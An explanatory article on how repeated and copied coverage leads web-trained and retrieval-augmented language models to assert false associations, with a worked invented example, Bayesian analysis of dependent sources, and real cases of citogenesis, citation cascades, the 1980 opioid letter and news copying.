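# How the volume of coverage leads retrieval-augmented and web-trained language models to false associations

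## How does a widely repeated claim get into a model's answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as whether a medicine is safe, what a politician did or which product to buy. The answers draw on the huge collection of web pages, books and computer code that the model learned from, and on a small set of web pages that the chatbot looks up after the question arrives.

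A model's training data and the documents it retrieves can each contain the same statement many times. Researchers therefore ask whether the volume of coverage, meaning the number of documents that state or mention a link between two things, leads models to assert false associations, such as a false link between a person and a crime.

In an invented example, a customer gets a rash a week after installing company X's water filter and tells a local news site that the filter caused it. The site publishes the story without checking it, and seven other sites republish or reword the article. Later, a consumer laboratory publishes a test that found no irritant in the filtered water, and a skin clinic publishes a report that the customer's rash came from a new detergent. The filter is harmless, but the web now holds eight articles that say "company X's water filter causes rashes" and two pages that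 say otherwise.

### Through training

During training, an algorithm runs the model over a huge amount of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word.

That measure is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose ten training passages begin "Company X's filter", and eight continue with "causes rashes" and two with "is safe". If the model gives the first continuation probability *p* and the second 1 − *p*, its average error is −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. The model therefore predicts this text best by giving "causes rashes" a probability of 0.8, whether or not the filter causes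 rashes.

In real training, eight articles against two do not translate into an 80% chance of a false answer. Articles rarely open with the same words, the same internal numbers are used for millions of unrelated sentences, and developers later train the model further to answer questions well. But the model still picks up how often words go together, including mere co-occurrence, which means that two terms appear in the same stretch of text, whatever the text says about them. The clinic's correction is also an instance of co-occurrence, since it mentions "company X", "filter" and "rash" together. A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from training alone.

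Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects part of the public web about once a month and gives the archive away. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of the 47 language models studied had used some filtered version of this data.

Common Crawl samples the web in a way that favours well-connected sites. It ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/*d* over all the other sites, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site one link away from two others and two links away from four more would score 2 + 4 × ½ = 4. In *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the project's mailing list, Sebastian Nagel told Stegrell (2023) that a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages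 that seldom change, as Common Crawl (2026) explains in a post on measuring coverage.

A claim copied on many sites has many chances to enter the sample, while a correction on an obscure site may never reach the model. If every page about the filter had an independent 50% chance of being collected, the probability of collecting at least one of the eight articles would be 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, compared with 50% for the laboratory's page.

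Developers then delete duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Filters for spam, length, language and other problems left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies removed two thirds of those, leaving 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their header or footer, left 9.8 billion. A final pass to remove repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A pipeline like this would reduce word-for-word reprints of the rash story to a single page.

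Reworded copies are harder to catch. The common tool, MinHash, estimates how many short runs of words two pages share. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a version built for a collection of old Polish texts. It uses runs of five words and counts two pages as duplicates if the runs they share make up at least 80% of all the distinct runs in the two pages. If an editor replaces every tenth word of the rash story, each replacement changes the five runs that contain it, so half of the original's runs survive. Counting the unshared half of each version as well, the overlap is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so both pages stay in the training data. Even pairs at the threshold can be missed, because the software saves time by comparing only pages whose compressed fingerprints match on at least one of eight blocks of eight values. A pair with 80% overlap has a 1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)⁸, or about 77%, chance of being compared.

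How many copies remain in the training data also depends on how widely developers search for them. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) points out that FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, still holds many copies that recur across crawls because its builders removed duplicates from each crawl separately. *ManufactuBERT* adds a filter that compares pages by meaning, which can catch rewordings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches for exact and near-copies within each source and across the whole training mixture.

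Some developers remove duplicate pages but still use the number of copies to decide how much weight to give the page they keep. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection covering more than a thousand languages, keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates and uses the group's size to decide how often training should repeat that page, up to ten times. It repeats pages most often when they come from group sizes that do best on its quality filters. In French, pages with no copies and pages with enormous numbers of copies did badly on those filters, so they are repeated little. Under such a scheme, training could repeat a story with eight near-identical copies several times but include a correction that nobody reprinted only once. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a collection of European Portuguese pages, describes an optional weight that rises with the number of copies but stops rising for very large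 groups. *Olmo 3* discards the count as a weak sign of quality and repeats pages that a quality classifier scores highly, but like the other two, it doesn't check whether a page's claims are true.

### Through retrieval

A model's stored knowledge stops at the date of the last training text and comes without references. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems. A RAG system searches for documents, places the best matches in the model's prompt (the text the model receives before it starts to write) and has the model answer from them.

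Someone asks a chatbot, "Does company X's water filter cause rashes?" The system usually rewrites the question into one or more search queries. A retriever then scores the documents in its index against each query. In the plain design that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take as their baseline, software turns the query and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

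sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The system sorts documents by this score and passes the top *k* to the model. The formula takes in the query and one document. It has no term for who published the page or whether anyone checked it, so a clinical guideline and a machine-written post on the same topic can score about the same. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, point out that the retriever typically scores each document by itself, but the model receives them all together.

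Pages with the same text get the same score, so they rank together. Suppose the eight articles about the rash, which use nearly the same words as the question, score between 0.84 and 0.86. The laboratory's page, headed "No irritants in company X filter water", scores 0.79, and the clinic's page about detergent scores 0.71. Everything else in the index scores lower. The number of slots then determines which of these pages the model receives.

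| Slots in the prompt | Articles repeating the claim | Corrections | Other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, with the eight articles merged into one | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With eight slots or fewer, both corrections are left out, although they are in the index and answer the question. With ten, they are included but make up only a fifth of the text. At 300 words a page, the model receives 2,400 words blaming the filter and 600 clearing it. Merging the eight copies leaves one page blaming the filter and two clearing it, even though there is no new evidence about the filter.

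Large search engines merge copies, so the example with eight word-for-word reprints fits a bare RAG system better than a commercial one. Google groups pages with similar content when it builds its index and picks one "canonical" page to represent each group. Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?*, a December 2025 guide for website owners, describes the same practice in AI search and warns that the chosen page may be outdated. Merging offers less protection when the copies are reworded, as is also the case in training.

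Other ranking rules can help or hinder a widely repeated claim. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, it generally shows no more than two pages from one site among the top results, but this limit doesn't affect eight articles on eight sites. Google also uses links between pages as a signal, and a story that many sites carry has more chances to collect links. It tries to place original reporting above pages that merely cite it, but in the rash case the original reporting is the local site's unchecked interview.

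Nobody outside the companies can say how far such rules apply inside a chatbot. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface and logged its searches. Of the pages the model retrieved, 97% were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. Every page it cited came from its own search.

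The consumer version of ChatGPT uses similarly few pages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the search traffic behind its answers between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, an answer drew on about 23 main candidate pages and cited between six and seven. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which often searched in several rounds, gathered about 74 candidates and cited about eight. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a page that corrects a false claim, but that page may still not be among the few cited.

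Once the pages are in the prompt, the model predicts the next word as it did in training, but the retrieved text now shifts the probabilities. The model could treat the eight articles as eight independent sources, treat them as one, or ignore them all and rely on its stored knowledge. The design of RAG doesn't determine which of these happens, so experiments are needed to find out.

The two routes also mix. In the same logs, Chen and Koudas found that the model often added brands it already knew to its search queries. In 46% of cases where an answer named a brand the question had not mentioned, no cited page named it either. A model that had learned the rash story in training could search for "company X filter rash" when the user had asked only for a good water filter, and retrieve the story again.

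### Documents, independent sources and truth

How many documents say that the filter causes rashes? Among the ten pages, eight do and two disagree.

Sources are independent if they gathered their information separately, so that one can be wrong without the other being wrong for the same reason. All eight articles rely on one customer's guess, so they count as one source for the claim. The laboratory and the clinic each did their own work, so they count as two independent sources against it.

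Neither the number of documents repeating a claim nor the number of independent sources behind it establishes that the claim is true. A chemist who finds a real contaminant in a new filter and publishes the result once is right, even with only one document and one source. Two laboratories with separately faulty instruments can both report a contaminant that isn't there, although they are independent sources. Independent agreement can be good evidence of what is in the water, but the claim is true only if the contaminant is there.

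The three also differ in how hard they are to determine. Software can count documents instantly. To count sources, someone has to find out where each writer got the information, which is often unclear from news articles. Checking the truth takes a laboratory, or at least a reader who knows which laboratory to believe. The document count also depends on what people choose to publish. If the laboratory and the clinic had published nothing, all the coverage would have blamed the filter.

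Engineers who test RAG systems often measure faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved documents support each statement in the answer. If the chatbot replies, "Yes, company X's water filter causes rashes, according to several news reports," and eight of the ten pages it retrieved say so, a test that looks for a supporting page would pass the answer even though it is false. A link to the source doesn't protect the user either, because it leads to a real article that says what the chatbot said it did. The worry about false inputs is older than electronic computers. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, opens its chapter on retrieval with Charles Babbage's story of being asked whether his calculating machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

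## When is repetition good evidence that a claim is true?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a repeated claim should change a reader's belief. For example, a reader who knows nothing about company X's water filter might start with a probability, or prior, of 0.5 that it causes rashes. We assume that each report on the filter has a 0.65 probability of being right, whether the filter is harmful or harmless.

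### Copies and separate reports

A report blaming the filter has a probability of 0.65 if the filter causes rashes and 0.35 if it doesn't. The report therefore multiplies the reader's odds that the filter causes rashes by 0.65/0.35, or 1.857. Those odds start at 1 to 1, so one report raises them to 1.857 to 1, a probability of 1.857/2.857, or 0.65.

If three reporters investigate separately and all blame the filter, the reader multiplies by that factor three times. The probability becomes

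0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) = 0.2746 / 0.3175 ≈ 0.865

Now suppose that one reporter investigated and two websites copied the article word for word. Once the first article blamed the filter, each copy was certain (probability 1) to blame it too, whether or not the filter was at fault. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1/1, and the probability stays at 0.65 no matter how many copies there are.

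The two ways of counting lead to opposite conclusions about the filter. If a reader treats all ten pages as independent, two of the eight reports of rashes cancel the two corrections, and the remaining six give a probability of about 98% that the filter causes rashes. If the reader counts the eight articles as one source, there is one report against two corrections, and the probability is 35%. Even 35% is too high, because it treats a customer's guess as being as reliable as a laboratory test.

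Often the text of the pages doesn't show whether they are copies or independent reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule can always tell the two apart from the reports' content alone. If two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time, a reader should be 70% confident in the claim if the second is a copy, and about 84.5% confident if it is independent. A rule that uses only the reports' content must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them. Similar wording can suggest copying, but a rewritten copy may look original, and two laboratories with the same result may describe it in nearly the same words.

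### Sources that share some of their errors

Most sources on the web are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Suppose *k* laboratories each estimate how much of an irritant is in the filtered water. Their errors follow a bell curve with variance *v*, and the errors of any two laboratories have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the *k* estimates then has variance *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. The average of *n* fully independent estimates would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent laboratories that the *k* laboratories are worth:

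*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives this result. Ten laboratories are equivalent to 10 independent ones when ρ is 0 and to 1 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so the last eight together add less than one independent laboratory would.

Adding more laboratories hardly helps. With ρ still at 0.5, a hundred are worth 100/50.5, or 1.98. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *k* shows why:

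*n* = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

As *k* grows, (1 − ρ)/*k* shrinks towards zero, so *n* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. This limit is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 for a correlation of only 0.1. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low".

Bara derives the same formula by splitting each error into two parts. Suppose every laboratory tests water from the same contaminated jar. The contamination, with variance σ², affects every reading equally, while each laboratory's own errors, with variance ν², average out. The average of *m* readings therefore has variance σ² + ν²/*m*. More readings from the same jar cannot bring this below σ², so the laboratories would need a second jar to do better. The correlation ρ is the contamination's share of the variance of a single reading, σ²/(σ² + ν²).

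Ignoring the errors that repeated readings share makes a reader far too confident. Bara had a small language model read invented company memos and estimate each company's revenue, up to 32 times per memo. A formula then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated the readings as independent, the range contained the true revenue in 94% of cases with one reading but only 26% with 32, because it had narrowed around their shared errors. With 16 readings, each of a separate memo, the range contained the true revenue in 93% of cases.

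Human experts share errors too, since they often have the same training and data. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how such overlaps make experts' judgements agree. In one study it cites, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Economic models reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because good forecasters also agree when they are all close to the truth.

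News reports usually say whether something happened, which calls for a slightly different calculation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an exact version as a benchmark for testing language models. In its set-up, a source forms a view that may be wrong, and three reporters each pass it on with some chance of garbling it. Each report is still right 65% of the time overall. The dependence δ is the correlation between one reporter being right and another being right. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, as a multiple of the weight of one independent report. The last column converts that weight into the probability that the claim is true, given a starting probability of 0.5.

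| Dependence δ | Second report adds | Third report adds | Weight of all three | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.650 |

The top and bottom rows match the three separate reporters and the three verbatim copies. In the row for 0.3, the source is right 74.9% of the time and each reporter garbles its view 19.9% of the time. A second report that agrees with the first helps because it makes garbling less likely. A third helps less because the reader is already fairly sure what the source thinks, and knowing this for certain would only raise the probability that the claim is true to 74.9%.

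Counting each source once is therefore a mistake when its reports are only partly dependent. It would give 0.65 in all four rows, which is correct only in the last row.

### Why agreement often does point to the truth

A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so sources that work independently seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two laboratories separately test which of eight chemicals is in the water. Each names the right chemical 65% of the time and each of the seven wrong ones 5% of the time. Both are right with probability 0.65², or 42.25%, and both make the same mistake with probability 7 × 0.05², or 1.75%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 96% of the time.

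That figure depends on the wrong results being spread across different chemicals. If a flaw in the standard method makes every wrong result point to the same chemical, both laboratories make the same mistake with probability 0.35², or 12.25%. When they agree, they are then right only 78% of the time, even though neither has seen the other's work and each is as accurate as before.

Majorities of independent people also do better than their members. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* describes how philosophers who think the number of people holding a view matters rely on this effect. Their opponents reply that dependence can make a group less competent than its members. In an extreme case, all three people are right on 47.5% of questions,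 and on the rest two of them share a mistake while the third is right, with each person taking an equal turn as the third. Each is still right 65% of the time, but the majority is right only 47.5% of the time.

### What a reprint can add

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson facing two rival experts should side with the one whom more experts support. He argues that the number of supporters can be worthless as evidence, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from them tells the layperson nothing new. Hearing a rumour from four people who repeat it without checking likewise tells the layperson no more than hearing it from one of them.

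Goldman backs this up with Bayes' rule. If X believes a claim and Y agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence for the claim only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

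A reprint can pass this test if the editor checks stories first. If she reprints 80% of the true stories that reach her and 40% of the false ones, her reprint doubles the odds that a story is true, which raises the probability of the filter claim from 0.65 to 0.79. If she reprints 80% of both true and false stories, the probability stays at 0.65. Coordinated publishing also fails the test, because twenty sites paid by a competitor to attack the filter would have published their articles whether or not the filter was harmful. Ideally, the reader would also know how many editors saw the story and turned it down, but the web has no record of those decisions.

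Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's examples isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but gives a qualified defence of doing so.

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that an opinion that depends on someone else's can still add support. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give another, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's working first, his answer adds support. It also adds a little if he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, because that gives an outsider a second opinion about her reliability. Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copied blindly. Goldman's ratio gives the same results, which means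 much of the disagreement is about how often people who repeat a claim have checked it.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a reader may treat experts' opinions as independent and count them. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person, so independence is a poor default assumption. His answer looks even stronger for news sites, where reprinting is routine.

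Sources can also be dependent without copying. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. Dawn goes by head movements and judges a chicken to be female. Millions of other people go by its strut and judge it to be male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an outsider should give the two answers equal odds, because once one person has used the strut method, everyone else who uses it is certain to get the same answer. Similarly, if eight bloggers each test their water with the same faulty brand of test strip, the other seven results add little to the first.

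Agreement between sources isn't enough to show how they depend on each other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. They may have had similar training, read the same test results or talked to each other, and each possibility requires a different calculation. Independent evidence isn't always better. When nobody knows how reliable a measuring device is, repeating a test on it can be more informative than running one test on a second device, because consistent results suggest that the first device isn't producing noise.

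Pilditch and colleagues also argue that current Bayesian methods can't represent even a small social network in which the sources talk to one another. Researchers can therefore only estimate the right answer for the live web, though they can calculate it for an experiment in which they control who copied whom.

### People make the same mistake

In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported that students rated plausible statements as more likely to be true if they had come across them in an earlier session. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues confirmed this illusory truth effect across dozens of experiments. By Bayes' rule, reading the same statement again should not change the odds that it is true.

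In other experiments, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) found that people count information twice when it reaches them through two sources that share an origin, a mistake known as correlation neglect. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil showed people several articles supporting a claim. The readers were about as convinced when all the articles relied on one original source as when each had its own. According to Pilditch and colleagues, people overlook shared evidence but seem to judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

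## How does one mistake come to look like many sources?

The eight articles about company X's water filter are easy to count as one source because the example gives their history. Journalists, doctors and computer scientists have traced several real errors that spread through encyclopedia edits, scientific references, news reprints and, more recently, AI systems.

### Citogenesis

Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" in his webcomic *xkcd* in 2011. It means a loop in which a publication copies an unsourced claim and is then cited as its source. In the comic, someone adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, and a hurried writer repeats it in an article. A Wikipedia user who doubts the fact finds the article online and adds it to the page as a reference. Other writers see the reference and repeat the fact.

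In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, an American relative of the raccoon. Breves had seen coatis at the Iguaçu Falls and mistaken them for aardvarks, and as a private joke wrote that people also call the animal the "Brazilian aardvark". Nobody had used the name online before. About a year later, Breves searched for it and found it on hundreds of websites. On 21 June 2010, *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Metro* and *The Daily Telegraph* all used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. A Wikipedia editor then cited a newspaper article as evidence for the name. The name also appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. In May 2014, Eric Randall revealed the joke in *The New Yorker*, and Wikipedia's editors removed the name.

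The four newspapers probably worked from the same press release or agency report, though they look like four sources. They ran their stories on the same day, and both the *Express* and the *Metro* said about ten of the animals were in Cumbria. Whoever wrote the original report had probably looked at Wikipedia. A reader who followed Wikipedia's reference would have found a national newspaper article that gave no sign of the joke.

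Another false claim lasted ten years. On 6 February 2012, a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned students not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned that a friend had named a false inventor in its article on toasters. After the lecture, a student called Alex replaced that name with a classmate's, Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. In February 2013, Alex wrote a Wikipedia biography of MacMasters, with a photograph of Alex edited to look like a 19th-century portrait. *The Scotsman*, *The Mirror*, museums, government bodies and several books repeated the story, and Alex and others cited some of these publications on Wikipedia as proof. The Bank of England included MacMasters among 989 eligible candidates for its £50 note. In July 2022, a teenager in Kent noticed that the photograph looked edited and posted about it on Reddit. Members of a forum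 for critics of Wikipedia then worked out that the biography was a hoax.

A wrong date can be as hard to remove as a hoax. In 2009, someone wrote on Wikipedia that the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but Wikipedia's editors normally rely on published reports, and the BBC is usually reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after the television station KSNV reported on the mistake in 2019, which gave them an article to cite.

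Dates can expose such a loop. In 2014, an anonymous user wrote on Wikipedia that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When somebody questioned this, another user cited an article in *The Northern Echo* published after the Wikipedia edit. Gorman later denied the story on television. The edit history shows that the claim is older than its reference, but a language model that retrieves the page receives only the claim and the reference.

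We know about these cases because somebody eventually noticed them, so they can't show how common citogenesis is.

### Citation cascades

Scientific papers list their references, so readers can trace a claim through an entire field. A citation cascade is the spread of a claim through papers that cite one another instead of the original data. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the cascade behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscle.

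Greenberg searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for English-language work on the protein, related molecules and muscle disease up to October 2007. Of 766 candidate papers, 242 discussed the claim, using 675 citations to back their statements. Greenberg classified 636 of the citations as supporting the claim, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical, and recorded which papers contained relevant data. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers.

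The four most influential papers with data from patients all supported the claim. They came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of 35 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Later papers cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive papers.

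Greenberg divided the distortions into citation bias, amplification and invention. Invention covers several practices, four of which appear in the table.

| Distortion | What authors do | Example from the 242 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore evidence against the claim | In papers on animal and cell models of the disease, 31 of 32 citations to patient data went to the four supportive papers |
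| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | One review article lay on 63% of all citation paths |
| Invention: citation diversion | Cite a finding but change its meaning | Three papers treated a study as confirmation, although three of its five patients had none of the protein and two had it in only a few fibres |
| Invention: citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | A paper suggested that protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that they come first |
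| Invention: dead end citation | Cite a paper that doesn't address the point | 9 of 37 citations about when the protein appears |
| Invention: back door | Cite conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Reviews multiply these paths. If a review cites four data papers and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 40 routes from a later paper to a data paper, without any new experiment. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view. Four reviews from one research group were on 95% of all paths. The three citations that misreported the five-patient study led to 7,848 supportive paths within ten years.

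Greenberg tested whether the claim would have gained the same standing if authors had cited the evidence on both sides. In a simulation, he had the papers that supported the claim also cite critical papers that had comparable content and were available at the time. An algorithm scored each paper's authority from the pattern of citations, much as many search engines score web pages from links. In the real network, the ten top-scoring papers all supported the claim. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

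The simulation is good evidence that selective citation could produce the apparent consensus. It doesn't show whether the claim is true, because Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle and readers can reasonably disagree about what some of the cited sentences mean. Greenberg also points out that many cascades start from sound data, since researchers often have good reason to trust a colleague's published opinion.

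Authors have incentives to join a cascade whether or not the claim behind it is sound. A proposal that builds on an accepted claim may be easier to fund, and Greenberg found citation bias or invention in eight of nine successful grant applications that dealt with the protein. Negative results also spread poorly. Scientists who found the protein could write about it for years, while those who found little or none had nothing further to report and seldom cited their own findings again.

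Researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere in medicine. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation analysis of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fifty-one follow-up studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) examines the idea that some patients who seem addicted to opioids are really seeking relief from under-treated pain. By 2014, it had been discussed in 224 articles, but only 18 of them added an anecdotal or theoretical argument for or against it, and none tested it.

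### The 1980 letter on opioids

Even an accurate report can start a cascade if later authors stretch what it found. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite the wide use of narcotics in hospitals. The letter, which the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes in full, doesn't give doses or lengths of treatment.

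In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues in Toronto reported that other publications had cited the letter 608 times by the end of March that year. About 440 of these citations (72%) presented it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and about 490 (81%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. A 1998 paper described pain patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". A 2014 publication on morphine for cancer patients still cited "Porter and Jick's study".

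Counting those 440 or so publications as separate evidence would mean counting one search of hospital records about 440 times. The search also had little bearing on what happens when patients with long-term pain take opioids at home, which was the question many doctors faced. David Juurlink, one of the Toronto researchers, told the BBC that the title of the letter and the name of the journal mattered more than the letter's content. An author who read only the title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", would not learn that the patients were in hospital.

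How much harm the citations did is harder to establish. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on medical care. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* identifies the letter as one of 15 articles the industry used to support five claims about its products. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin went on sale. The citation counts can't separate the letter's influence from that of the marketing that helped spread it.

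The journal has since attached a warning that authors have "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter. The warning helps people who open the letter, but it doesn't appear in the hundreds of papers that cite the letter. A RAG system could retrieve several of those papers without retrieving the letter or the warning.

### News copying

News articles seldom list their sources, so researchers have to infer copying from the text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) uses a random sample of 200,000 English articles from CC-News, a collection of news pages. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019.

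Their software ran MinHash, the tool that developers use to find near-copies in training data, on the first 2,000 characters of each article. It linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated overlap in runs of five words was at least 60%. It then joined linked articles into copy chains, so if article A matched B and B matched C, all three belonged to one chain.

The software found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample. These articles formed 12,243 chains, of which 7,550 spanned two outlets, 3,858 spanned three to five, 670 spanned six to ten and 165 spanned eleven to fifty. A chain of eight outlets with the same rash story would therefore be unusually long for this sample. Counting each chain as one article reduces the sample from 200,000 articles to about 174,500.

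The researchers also examined 150 of the linked pairs to find out why the texts matched.

| Reason for the match | What happened | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | Two titles in one media group shared an article | 40 |
| Syndication | An outlet licensed material from a non-agency source, such as a columnist or a radio network | 22 |
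| Press release | Both outlets reproduced the same release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | One site republished another outlet's article | 1 |
| Detector error | The stories differed but shared standard text, such as a login page or paywall notice | 27 |

The match reflected real dependence in 123 of the 150 pairs, a precision of 82%. Fewer than half of those 123 came from wire copy, and half came from sharing within a media group or through syndication. A reader looking for agency credits would therefore miss much of the copying. An AI assistant drafted the labels, which is a weakness, but two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They chose the same category for 84 pairs and agreed on all 100 about whether the articles were dependent.

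All 27 errors came from standard text, so the researchers deleted every line that appeared in at least 20 articles. The software then linked 119 of the 150 pairs, and 116 of those links were correct, a precision of 97%, but it no longer found seven real copies. The share of articles with a near-copy remained 18.9%, so false matches don't explain the result. Changing the minimum overlap also made little difference, with a share of 19.9% at 50% overlap and 17.4% at 70%.

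The true rate of copying is probably well above 18.9%. The sample holds only about 28% of the full collection, so if an article has one copy elsewhere in the collection, there is roughly a 28% chance that the sample includes that copy. If an article has three copies, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. Copies outside the collection are not counted at all.

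The software also misses reworded copies. In a test with 200 articles, it recognised 92% of reprints that were missing their agency credit, first line and final 30%. But when three language models each reworded the same 200 articles, it recognised none of the 600 rewrites. The news sample predates the public release of ChatGPT, and a publisher can now get such a rewrite in seconds.

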